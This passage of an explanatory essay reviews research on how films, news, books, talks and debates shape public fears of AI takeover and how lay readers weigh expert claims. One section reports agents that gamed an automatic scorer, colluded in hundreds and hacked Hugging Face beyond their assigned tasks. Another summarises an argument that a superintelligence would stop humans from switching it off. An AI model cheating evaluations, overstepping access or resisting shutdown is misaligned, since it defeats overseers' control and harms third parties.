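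The advantage of the science fiction fans nearly disappeared. Each step up the four-level viewing scale went with 0.04 points more support, which is not significantly different from zero. Neither science fiction viewing nor total television viewing predicted how people's attitudes changed by the autumn. The result for total viewing counts against Gerbner's original form of cultivation theory. Following technology news did predict a change. The attitudes of people who followed it most shifted about 0.3 points further in AI's favour than those of people who followed it least.

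Brewer and colleagues also held news use and conversation about technology constant, which can understate the effect of films. If a film makes someone start reading about AI, and the reading changes their mind, part of the film's effect will show up as an effect of the news.

Science fiction did matter in combination with other habits. Among people who followed technology news closely, the model predicted a score of 2.89 for science fiction fans and 2.30 for non-viewers. Among fans, it predicted 2.65 for those who never talked about technology and 1.77 for those who talked about it regularly. Brewer and colleagues suggest that mostly positive news made the friendly robots seem more realistic than the evil ones, while the evil ones were better material for conversation. They had predicted the result for news, but they had made no prediction about fans who talk about technology and explained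 that result only afterwards. Together, the combinations explained less than one additional percent of the variation in attitudes, and the scores describe people at the extremes, who were probably few.

A 2015 survey of 1,541 Americans by Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee, cited by Pintér, found that people who watched more science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI. The correlation was only about 0.06, and the question about viewing also covered superheroes, vampires and zombies. The result may conflict less than it seems to with that of Brewer and colleagues, because Liang and Lee asked about fear, while Brewer and colleagues asked about support for development, funding and a ban. A person can want more AI research and also fear where it will lead, much as respondents in Lee's 1963 survey could find the computer both useful and awesome.

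### Showing people a film

Randomly assigning people to films prevents self-selection. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two feature films. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief befriends the robot that looks after him. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which has no robots, is about journalists and a man who says he is building a time machine. After the film, and again about two weeks later, the students answered questions about robots that care for the elderly.

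The students who had seen the robot film had a much clearer idea of what such a robot could do, by a full point on a five-point scale, and the difference lasted at least two weeks. But they were not significantly more willing to use one. The difference in willingness was 0.16 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.7, so the film could have made them somewhat more willing or slightly less.

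Appel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that science fiction leads to greater acceptance of technology. They rely on an indirect path, in which the film gave students a clearer idea of the robot, students with a clearer idea felt that robots fitted their values better, and those students were more willing to use one. But only the film was assigned at random. Students who already liked the thought of a robot carer may have found it easier to imagine what the robot would do, in which case the causation would partly run the other way. If the film did raise acceptance by this path, something else about it may have lowered acceptance again. Appel and colleagues mention that a clear idea of a new technology can also put people off.

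The experiment gives little support to the idea that transportation, or absorption in a story, changes how people respond to it. The students found both films about equally absorbing, but those who were more absorbed in the robot film did not respond to it differently from those who were less absorbed. With 29 people in that group, the experiment could have detected only a large difference. *Robot and Frank* is also a gentle film, and Appel and colleagues accept that a film about dangerous technology might have had a more negative effect.

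We would learn more about takeover fear if somebody assigned a few thousand people to watch *The Terminator* or another thriller and asked them months later how likely they thought a takeover was. Pintér found few experiments of any kind and no long-term studies. In one experiment, Ardra Kumar and S. Rukmini questioned 128 engineering students who had watched films and read an article on humans and robots. Nearly half thought a technological takeover was realistic. But Pintér could not find out what the students had thought beforehand, so they may already have believed this.

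### The example that comes to mind

When Brewer and colleagues asked people for the first thing that came to mind about AI, 29% mentioned robots and 11% mentioned science fiction. *The Terminator* or Skynet, its murderous computer system, was the most common fictional example, but only 35 of the 1,936 respondents named either. Another 56 wrote about AI taking over or ending the world.

Only about 1% of the respondents mentioned both a danger and a work of science fiction. People who named a fictional AI were no less supportive of AI than others once the researchers accounted for their other characteristics, whereas people who mentioned a danger were clearly less supportive. Apparently, people can think of Skynet without being afraid of it. However, many of the answers were only a word or two long, and somebody who wrote "Terminator" may have felt no need to explain further.

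People often use these stories as shorthand. Pintér describes a study in which Emma Hughes and Jenny Kitzinger listened to 20 British focus groups discuss genetically modified crops, stem cells and nanotechnology. Participants often mentioned science fiction, but many did so as a joke or a criticism, or to sum up a worry they could also explain in other ways. Respondents in Young and Carpenter's survey rarely cited science fiction as a reason for opposing autonomous weapons, and wrote about moral and tactical problems instead. These findings are evidence against the simple view that films cause the fear, although people do not always know where their fears come from.

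A fictional example may have more influence when a text tells people how to interpret it. Brewer and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which James Bingaman and others showed people pictures of AI with a text that presented it either as progress or as a danger out of control. Support was lowest when the text about danger came with menacing images, such as Skynet, and highest when the text about progress came with friendly robots. Journalists often make such pairings. When a United Nations official called for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2014, news reports used a stock photo of attacking Terminators, according to Good Authority's *The Skynet Factor*.

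A picture like that also shapes the sort of takeover readers imagine, and many people know little else about AI. *Scary Robots*, by Cave and Coughlan, reports a representative British survey in which only 42% of respondents could give a plausible definition of AI. Someone who expects metal soldiers with red eyes may dismiss the idea of a takeover altogether, or may watch for robots and overlook software that people can no longer control.

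## How news stories, books and talks change people's estimate of the danger

Researchers have tested the effects of news stories and arguments more often than those of films, partly because a headline takes only seconds to read. People who read or hear a warning about AI usually rate the danger higher afterwards. The rise tends to be modest, and researchers have mostly measured it within the hour. A higher rating could mean that people understood the danger better or just that they were more afraid.

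### The charge that extinction stories are a distraction

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A few weeks later, the journal *Nature* published an editorial against talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 paper that disputes the editorial, quotes it as saying that such "fearmongering narratives" are not constructive. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru regards talk of extinction as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies.

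*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the charge that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now as an argument with two premises. The first is that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, helps AI companies steer public discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future AI. The second is that anything with these effects distracts from present harm. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

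Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the investment. Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the money and the worry. Some of the money could also fund work on present harms. The executives signed the 2023 statement together with academics, politicians and philanthropists. These replies are fair, but they show only that critics have not proved the charge. Uuk, one of Swoboda's colleagues, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk.

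Between February and June 2024, Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to test whether extinction stories distract readers from AI's present harms. Some participants saw five headlines with opening lines about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others saw headlines about present harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

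As expected, people who read the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted them from present harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Experiment | Rating of present harms | Change after extinction headlines | Significant after correction for many tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
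| February 2024, 3,000 Americans | AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Yes |
| May 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| | Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | No |
| June 2024, 4,800 Americans | AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.12 | No |
| | Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | +0.11 | No |
| | Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.07 | No |

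Only one of the six ratings fell. Correcting for multiple tests matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few striking results will appear by chance. When they repeated the question about impact in June, the change was slightly positive, with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.4. But the May and June results differ by more than chance would usually explain. The May experiment included Britons and asked each person to rate one present harm, while the June experiment asked about all of them. Extinction headlines may therefore have made some harms seem less important to some people.

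Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that discussing long-term AI risks distracts people from present ones. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that such discussion does not "automatically" come at the expense of present risks, which is about what the evidence supports. The LessWrong forum essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* overstates the finding by saying that Hoes checked the claim and it "simply is not true".

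People can rate every danger as high, but parliaments have limited time and newspapers have limited front-page space. Critics such as Gebru worry mainly about regulation and public debate, where the claim that attention to one danger takes attention from others has not yet been tested.

Participants rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe, but rated the two about equal in impact. The equal impact ratings are strange if participants were picturing the end of humanity. Perhaps they judged each kind of danger by its own standard, as someone might call both a burst pipe and a war "very serious".

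### Tests of single news items in 2023

The Existential Risk Observatory had run a smaller, simpler test in April 2023. It asked 350 Americans its open question about the causes of human extinction, showed each group of 50 a different article or video about the danger from AI, and then asked the question again. It counted people as more aware if they added AI to their list or moved it up. By this measure, 52% became more aware after an item from *The Economist*, 48% after an essay in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and about 30% after each of two items from Fox News.

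People who have just read about extinction from AI can be expected to mention AI when asked about extinction. There was no comparison group, so the test could not separate a change of mind from a fresh memory or a wish to give the expected answer. The other questions have the same problem but are a little more informative. The average estimate of the chance of extinction from AI rose after each of the seven items, by 4 to 11 percentage points, and concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

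The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets have more effect. Over 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC or *Time*, compared with about 58% for Fox News. But with groups of 50, the gap of 22 points between *The Economist* and Fox News has a 95% interval from about 3 to 41 points, and it is the largest gap among seven groups. The outlets had also published different pieces. *Time* had two in the test. Yudkowsky's raised the average estimate by 11 points, while the other, co-written by the Observatory's director, Otto Barten, raised it by 4. To test the effect of trust, a researcher would need to show people the same article under different mastheads.

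### Describing AI as if it were a person

Some critics worry more about journalists' wording than about what they report. Many writers say that AI "thinks", "knows" or "decides". Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that such descriptions influence how people understand these systems and what roles people let them take. If so, journalists might reduce fear of a takeover by using other verbs.

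*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, published in June 2026, reports an experiment in which 718 Americans answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages about either language models (the technology behind chatbots) or the systems that recommend films and products. Half of the texts used human terms. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

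The wording made little or no difference. The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. With the two technologies combined, the data favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures, including fear that humans will lose control of AI, and were inconclusive on the other. For the texts about language models alone, the result on loss of control was inconclusive, so wording may still affect that fear when people read about language models.

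Readers may see a machine as a person without any prompting from a writer. Freire and colleagues describe a classic experiment in which people watched triangles and circles move around a screen and saw pursuit, conflict and fear. If people see emotions in moving shapes, an article that avoids the word "think" will probably not stop them from seeing a chatbot as someone. Readers have also seen AI described in human terms for years, and one careful text could hardly undo that.

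The content of a text had more effect than its verbs. Another 97 people read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks, one of which suggested that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they thought AI was worse for society and had less confidence in safety testing. Their answers about society were over 100,000 times more probable if opinions had changed than if they had not. The evidence on safety testing is weaker than it looks because the questions differed before and after the reading and everyone got them in the same order, so people may partly have been responding to harder questions.

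Several pages of warnings clearly worsened people's general opinion of AI, but it is uncertain whether they made anyone more afraid of a takeover. The group was so small that the surveys could have missed a modest effect, and the questions about loss of control changed between the two surveys.

### Messages that make people act

Signing a petition or writing to a politician takes more than concern. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to take actions like these. They wrote 18 messages, three for each of six themes. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. This method avoids a weakness of the ratings in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, where people could give everything a high score.

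Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and those about extinction came last. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages, so each message appeared about three times per respondent and over 3,500 times in total. Luck in the choice of respondents is therefore a minor problem. The bigger problem is that only three sentences represented the whole subject of extinction, and somebody else might have written better ones. A single message, about an AI therapist that "made me doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it pulled down the average for mental health.

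The method also only ranks the messages, with jobs first and extinction last, and doesn't measure how many people each one persuaded. Nobody in the test signed anything. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected their own job to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues, most of whom work for campaigning or policy organisations, suggest that extinction messages fail because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond poorly to dangers they cannot relate to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have not tested these explanations on AI. The first fits their results badly, since messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death and did better. The third fits well, because most people have had a job and can relate to losing one more easily than to an AI takeover,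 which nobody has experienced.

They recommend that campaigners talk about jobs and children to win support for safety tests and audits, which could also reduce the risk of extinction. This almost reverses the charge that warnings about extinction distract from present harms, since those harms would now draw attention to the distant risk. It also makes it harder for readers to judge a claim by its source, because someone who sees an advertisement about chatbots and children may have no way of knowing that its sponsors are mainly worried about extinction.

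### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Headlines and slogans can raise concern without giving much reason for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give their reasons at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, and Soares is its president.

1. Engineers do not design a modern AI system part by part. They train it, by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs improve, and nobody can tell from the numbers what the system will pursue.
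2. Training a system to succeed at long and difficult tasks produces a system that pursues goals persistently, whether or not it is conscious.
3. Its goals will differ from those its makers intended. Evolution shaped humans to seek food that is rich in energy, and humans went on to invent sweeteners with no calories.
4. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference. A superintelligence would therefore have reason to take what humans need to live, and to stop them from switching it off, without hating them at all.
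5. Humans would lose the conflict, and they would not get a second try.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments must stop anyone from building superintelligence. Their argument does not require the sudden intelligence explosion that El Louadi lists as the first step, although an explosion would leave people less time to notice a mistake.

Much of the dispute is about the third step. Today's language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, which may give them a better grasp of human values than earlier AI would have had. A defender of the book can answer that a system can understand what people want without wanting it too, as a con artist does with his victims. However, the sweetener analogy is a single case, and engineers can to some extent inspect and correct their results along the way, which was not possible in evolution.

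Other critics accept that a system might have the wrong goals but expect people to have many chances to intervene before it becomes too powerful. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. It depends on early mistakes being visible and on someone being willing to stop a profitable project because of them.

### An evening at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, about 180 people came to a talk on the book at Harvard University. Soares presented the argument for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then discussed it with him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, including the one about human writing. The audience asked questions afterward. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report the answers of the 89 people whose before and after surveys they could match.

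The main question was how likely it is that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. People chose among seven probability ranges. Using the middle of each range, Kestin and Soares calculated that the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but it can only move in jumps from one range to another. Most people, 54 of the 89, gave the same answer both times.

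The people who knew least about the subject moved most.

| How much people had heard of the argument | Number | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the talk, newcomers and experts gave similar estimates of the danger. By the end of the evening, people who had known less about the argument tended to give higher ones.

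One explanation is that newcomers were hearing the argument for the first time and had something to learn from it, while the experts had taken it into account years ago. A less flattering explanation is that the newcomers didn't know enough to see what was wrong with it. Both explanations fit the table equally well. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to make use of the objections, but two people lowering their estimates is weak evidence for that. Even if experts were as likely to raise their estimates as people who knew a great deal, there would be about an 8% chance that none of the ten experts would do so.

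The audience was also probably more worried about AI than most people, or at least more interested, since they chose to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate was 50% before Soares spoke. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to nearly the same question was 5%, although that question did not ask them to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. Another 40 people filled in only the first survey, and some of them may have left early because the argument did not impress them.

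Without a comparison group, we cannot say how much of the rise came from the argument. People may change an answer because someone asks them twice, or because they have spent an hour in a room full of worried people. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that attendees may have felt pressure to report a higher risk, which anonymous answers reduce but do not remove. Soares also co-wrote the study of his own talk, so he had an interest in the results and how people would interpret them, though there is no sign that this affected the numbers.

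Even with a perfect comparison group, the hardest problem would remain: nobody knows the true probability, so a change from 50% to 57% could be a step toward the truth or away from it. The share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%, with the largest gain among those who had known only a little. Kestin and Soares point out that people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, and interpret this as a sense of greater clarity. But persuasion can make people feel that clarity whether or not it makes their estimates more accurate, so the added confidence doesn't show that the estimates improved.

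To distinguish learning from persuasion, researchers could ask people to explain the argument and the best objection to it in their own words. They could also give half of the audience a version with a serious error. If the flawed version changed people's estimates of the danger just as much, they were probably responding more to the speaker than to the reasoning.

### The vote at the Munk Debate

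In June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, gave two sides equal time in Toronto to argue whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, and the AI researchers Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun argued that it does not. The share of the audience that agreed with the motion fell from 67% before the debate to 64% afterwards. Mitchell and LeCun won, because the Munk Debates give victory to the side that gains votes.

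At Harvard, the share of the audience who put the risk at 40% or more rose from 57% to 65%. The Toronto change was only three points, and the two evenings differed in many other ways, including three years of progress in AI, so comparing them gives only weak evidence that audiences move toward whoever gets the most time on stage. If audiences do move that way, the Harvard result would be little evidence of the argument's strength.

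The two events also measured different things. At the Munk Debate, someone who went from 90% sure of the motion to 60% sure would have voted the same way both times. A three-point fall in the total could mean that 3% of the audience changed sides, or that 20% went one way and 17% the other. Kestin and Soares matched individual answers, so we know that 29 people at Harvard moved up and 6 moved down, but we can't get such counts from the Munk Debate totals.

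### News of the Hugging Face break-in

Most people will never attend a debate about AI, but many saw the news in July 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident on July 21. The next day, the German broadcaster DW published *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), and *Scientific American* published *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026).

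Cameron also writes that the agent "ran amok". In the *Fortune* article *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, Nolan (2026) called the news a wake-up call and compared it to science fiction. None of the OpenAI statements Fatimah quotes contains the word "rogue".

Some experts objected at once to the word "rogue". In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, for *Scientific American*, Stokel-Walker (2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, who said the agent had done what it was asked to do and had cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant the model had developed malicious goals. A reader who sees only the headline has to guess which meaning the journalist intended, and many films show AI with malicious goals.

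Five weeks later, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on the agents' messages and written reasoning to report that OpenAI had unintentionally given some agents impossible tasks. These agents looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, and shared ideas with others. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Greenblatt (2026), a summary of the same title by one of the investigators, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

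One early headline was accurate. On the first day, Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, told *Fortune*'s readers that the models broke out "in order to cheat on an evaluation". Stokel-Walker's more specific explanation, that the agent wanted the hidden answers, was less accurate, although some agents did look for solutions to particular tasks.

The early stories also understated the scale, describing one agent or two models. METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, so Woodward's description is too generous. By late August, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) described agents that had escaped OpenAI's control, and the headline of TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals more on Hugging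 Face AI hack incident* used the phrases "swarm" and "pretty disturbing stuff". The wording is excitable, but hundreds of agents did work together.

METR's account also has limits. Its investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long records, though they say such agents are often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. What an agent writes while it works is also imperfect evidence of why it acts.

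If the account is right, the agents attacked a company to get a better score on a test and had no plan to rule anyone, so a reader who pictured a robot rebellion was mistaken. The incident is still some evidence for the fourth step of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, which requires no rebellion, only that a system do harmful things because they are useful for some other goal. It is much weaker evidence that a far more capable system would have goals that conflict with human survival, or that people would be unable to stop it.

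## How a reader without training judges a technical claim

Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on neural networks. At the Munk Debate in 2023, they argued on opposite sides about whether AI threatens humanity's existence. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while LeCun puts it below 1%. At least one of them must be badly mistaken, and a lay reader cannot check either figure.

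Goldman argued, against some other philosophers, that a novice in this position can do more than trust experts blindly. We often know something about a speaker that bears on whether to believe them. If you were sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby described the make and colour of each passing car, you would probably believe them. If you then opened your eyes and saw that the speaker was wearing a blindfold, you would stop believing them, even though you had learned nothing about the cars.

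Goldman lists five sources of evidence that may help a novice choose between experts:

1. the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals by third parties, including degrees, jobs and prizes
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records.

### How much agreement is worth

Many people would start by counting the experts on each side. Whether this works depends on how the experts reached their views. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and then learns that an expert who is right about such questions 70% of the time believes it. The reader should now be 70% confident. In terms of odds, the expert's opinion has multiplied odds of 1 to 1 by 0.7 / 0.3. If an equally good expert works independently and agrees, the odds go up by the same factor again:

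(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.7 / 0.3) = 49 / 9, which is a probability of about 84%.

Now suppose that the second expert only repeats what the first one said. In Goldman's analysis, the reader should multiply the odds by

When one person already believes a technical claim, a second person's agreement is evidence for it only if the second person would be more likely to agree if the claim were true than if it were false. The strength of that evidence is the ratio of those two probabilities, both calculated given that the first person believes the claim.

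For someone who repeats everything the first expert says, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and the reader should stay at 70%, however many such followers there are. The ratio is also 1 (0.8 / 0.8) for someone who agrees with the first expert 80% of the time, whether or not he is right. Agreement should raise the reader's confidence only if the second expert might have noticed a mistake. If she would agree 90% of the time when the first expert is right but only 60% of the time when he is wrong, the ratio is 1.5 and the reader can go from 70% to about 78%.

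Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replied that Goldman's principle is not always true. Alexandra (2014), in *What to Believe Now*, a review of Coady's later book, illustrates the objection with climate science. Suppose most climate scientists rely on a few colleagues for the central evidence on global warming. They can still tell a competent climate scientist from an incompetent one, so their choice of whom to follow is itself evidence. Alexandra finds this persuasive.

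Endorsements from people who haven't studied the question themselves are persuasive, but they can add only limited support to an expert's claim. Suppose the reader does not know whether the expert is good, and right 90% of the time, or useless, and right 50% of the time. If both are equally likely, the reader should be 70% confident in what the expert says. A colleague who has never looked at the question then endorses the expert. If this colleague endorses 80% of good experts and 40% of useless ones, the chance that the expert is good rises from one half to two thirds, and the reader's confidence in the claim rises to about 77%. More such endorsements would raise it further, but never above 90%, because they can only show that the expert is good, and good experts are wrong 10% of the time. Agreement from independent experts could bring the reader much closer to certainty.

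Goldman's ratio can accommodate this case, because an expert who turns out to be right is more likely to be a good one, and so more likely to have the colleague's endorsement. Coady's objection therefore seems to be a reason to think that few real scientists are followers whose agreement is worthless as evidence, more than a problem for the formula.

Experts who don't copy each other can also fail to be independent. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines millions of people who judge a chicken's sex by its strut, and one woman, Dawn, who judges it by its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time. If the millions call a chicken male and Dawn calls it female, an onlooker should not be almost certain it is male, because everyone who uses the strut will make the same mistake about the same chicken. Barnett suggests asking whether you could have predicted the other opinions from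 the first. If a hundred AI forecasters all extend the same graph into the future, we can predict most of their answers from one, so the hundred forecasts provide little more evidence than one.

### The objection that novices cannot use the list

The philosopher Neil Levy argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that Goldman's sources fail novices when they are most needed, because using them properly takes expertise. To know whether scientists agree too readily, for example, a novice would have to know how much trust is normal in their field. A biologist may reasonably accept the theory of evolution partly on the word of colleagues. In a long dispute, both sides can usually find people with excellent credentials. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, was an ally of the campaign to cast doubt on climate science. Each side also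 accuses the other of being motivated by money, and they may disagree about whose past claims turned out to be true.

Philosophers use the term "epistemic trespassing" for an expert's ruling on a question in someone else's field. Levy thinks a novice who decides between two experts does much the same thing with even less knowledge to draw on. He accepts that people look at credentials and interests, but says this only extends the trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust a professor, and someone who trusts a news channel will trust its guests. Two readers can therefore check credentials with equal care and reach opposite conclusions.

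This seems right about disputes in which one side is trying to mislead people, such as Levy's main example, climate change. It is less convincing as a case against using the list at all, because evidence can be useful without ending a dispute. Levy says that if a track record were easy to judge, people would already have used it and the dispute would be over. But a reader who goes from 50% to 65% confidence because one expert's predictions keep coming true has learned something, even if the other expert's supporters have not changed their minds. New evidence also arrives quickly in AI, so a reader may be able to judge something this year that no outsider could judge last year.

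### Why easy reading makes people confident

Readers who give up on comparing experts can try to judge the claim themselves. Popular accounts make this tempting because they are easy to understand. In a finding called the easiness effect, simplified science articles make readers more confident in their own judgement and less inclined to consult experts.

In an experiment published in 2017, Lisa Scharrer and colleagues at the University of Münster tested how readers without training judge health claims (Fradera, 2017, *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers*). They gave 73 Germans a booklet in which an imaginary friend asked about four claims, such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. A real article followed each question. Two articles came from publications for medical experts and two from the popular press, including the tabloid *Bild*, but the researchers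 did not tell participants which was which. Participants found both kinds credible. After the popular articles, however, they agreed more with the claims, felt more confident that they understood the issue, and saw less need to ask an expert. Scharrer's team suggested that simple accounts may give readers the impression that they already have "a fairly complete picture" (Times Higher Education, *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*).

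Chemistry World's *Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era* criticized the small sample. Tabloids and medical journals also differ in more than difficulty. A tabloid may leave out the doubts about a finding, which would give its readers less reason to disagree. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (2021) describes an earlier experiment by Scharrer's group that avoids this problem. Participants read the same arguments either with many technical terms or with those terms translated into familiar words. The translation alone made people agree more, trust their own judgement more and want an expert less.

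Other researchers have since found the effect in other fields and formats. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* (Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar, 2025) tested it on 179 people using animated summaries of scientific studies. People who saw plain-language versions found the studies more credible and felt better able to evaluate them than people who saw versions written for scientists. In the 2021 experiment, however, the effect depended on what readers already believed. In that experiment, 43 German students who firmly believed that humans cause climate change read short texts for and against that view, and easy wording made a difference only when a text supported it. Reading an argument against their beliefs seems to have reminded them that they were not experts, even when it was simply written.

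These experiments measured agreement and confidence, and neither is a mistake in itself. Readers benefit from believing a simple, accurate article, and may then have no further need for an expert. But they might feel just as sure after reading a simple article that was wrong. Scharrer's group found the effect even when the text came from an obviously unreliable source.

The easiness effect could help explain why people who knew only a little about the argument beforehand gained the most confidence at the Harvard talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. We can't tell, because nobody at Harvard heard a difficult version of the talk.

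### A little knowledge

In *Intermediate levels of scientific knowledge are associated with overconfidence*, Lackner and colleagues (2023) found that some knowledge of science may make readers more overconfident. They used four large surveys from Europe and the United States that contained factual questions about science. As *Intermediate science knowledge predicts overconfidence* (2024) explains, the measure of overconfidence was a tendency to give a wrong answer instead of "I don't know", so people did not have to rate their own knowledge. By this measure, people with middling knowledge were the most overconfident, and they also had the least positive attitudes to science.

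A wrong answer can be a guess, and the surveys cannot show that learning some science made anyone overconfident. The finding is still plausible, because someone who has read two popular books about AI may be able to follow most arguments on the subject without knowing which steps specialists dispute.

Light et al. (2022) found in *Knowledge overconfidence is associated with anti-consensus views on controversial scientific issues* that the people most opposed to the scientific consensus knew the least and thought they knew the most. This resembles the popular idea, often called the Dunning–Kruger effect, that ignorant people don't realize how little they know.

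However, McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* that simple arithmetic can produce a pattern in which the people who know least overestimate themselves most. In one study, 2,043 hospital visitors took a quiz about Covid-19. The bottom quarter got about 35% of the answers right and the top quarter about 55%, but people at every level rated their own knowledge at about 7 out of 10. Subtracting the scores from the ratings shows the bottom quarter overestimating themselves by 35 points and the top quarter by only 15, although the ratings had nothing to do with what anybody knew. When the same people said how certain they were of each answer, those who did worst were the least certain.

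McIntosh and colleagues asked 537 people in Britain how confident they were in each answer on a test of biology and probability. People who knew more were more confident, and people who were sceptical about vaccines were less confident. Lackner and colleagues did not use self-ratings, so the problem with subtraction does not apply directly to their result. Still, researchers have not settled which readers are most overconfident, so it would be unwise to dismiss people who are sure that AI is harmless, or that it will kill us, by assuming that only the ignorant are so certain.

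### The nonsense equation

Mathematics can impress readers who do not understand it. In *The nonsense math effect* (2012), Eriksson asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research reports to judge the quality of two studies, one in evolutionary anthropology and one in sociology, from their abstracts. Eriksson had added to one abstract a sentence from an unrelated paper that presented an equation as a mathematical model "developed to describe sequential effects". The equation made no sense there, but the abstract that contained it tended to get higher ratings.

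People with degrees in mathematics, science or technology were not more impressed by the equation. Eriksson's abstract also includes medicine among these degrees, but Good Authority's *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2013) reports that people with medical degrees were impressed.

This result and the easiness effect can both hold, even though an equation hardly makes an abstract easier to read, because ease and difficulty can impress readers in different ways. Plain language makes us feel that we can judge the matter ourselves, while an equation makes us think that the author knows more than we do. Salzmann and colleagues also mention experiments in which people found texts more credible when they contained references and details of method. A reader who is impressed by an equation treats it rather like a credential, perhaps while believing that they have weighed the argument. Genuine mathematics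 can have the same effect, so a popular book may gain credibility from a theorem that its readers can't follow, even if the theorem does little to support the conclusion.

### Arguments and credentials in the dispute about AI

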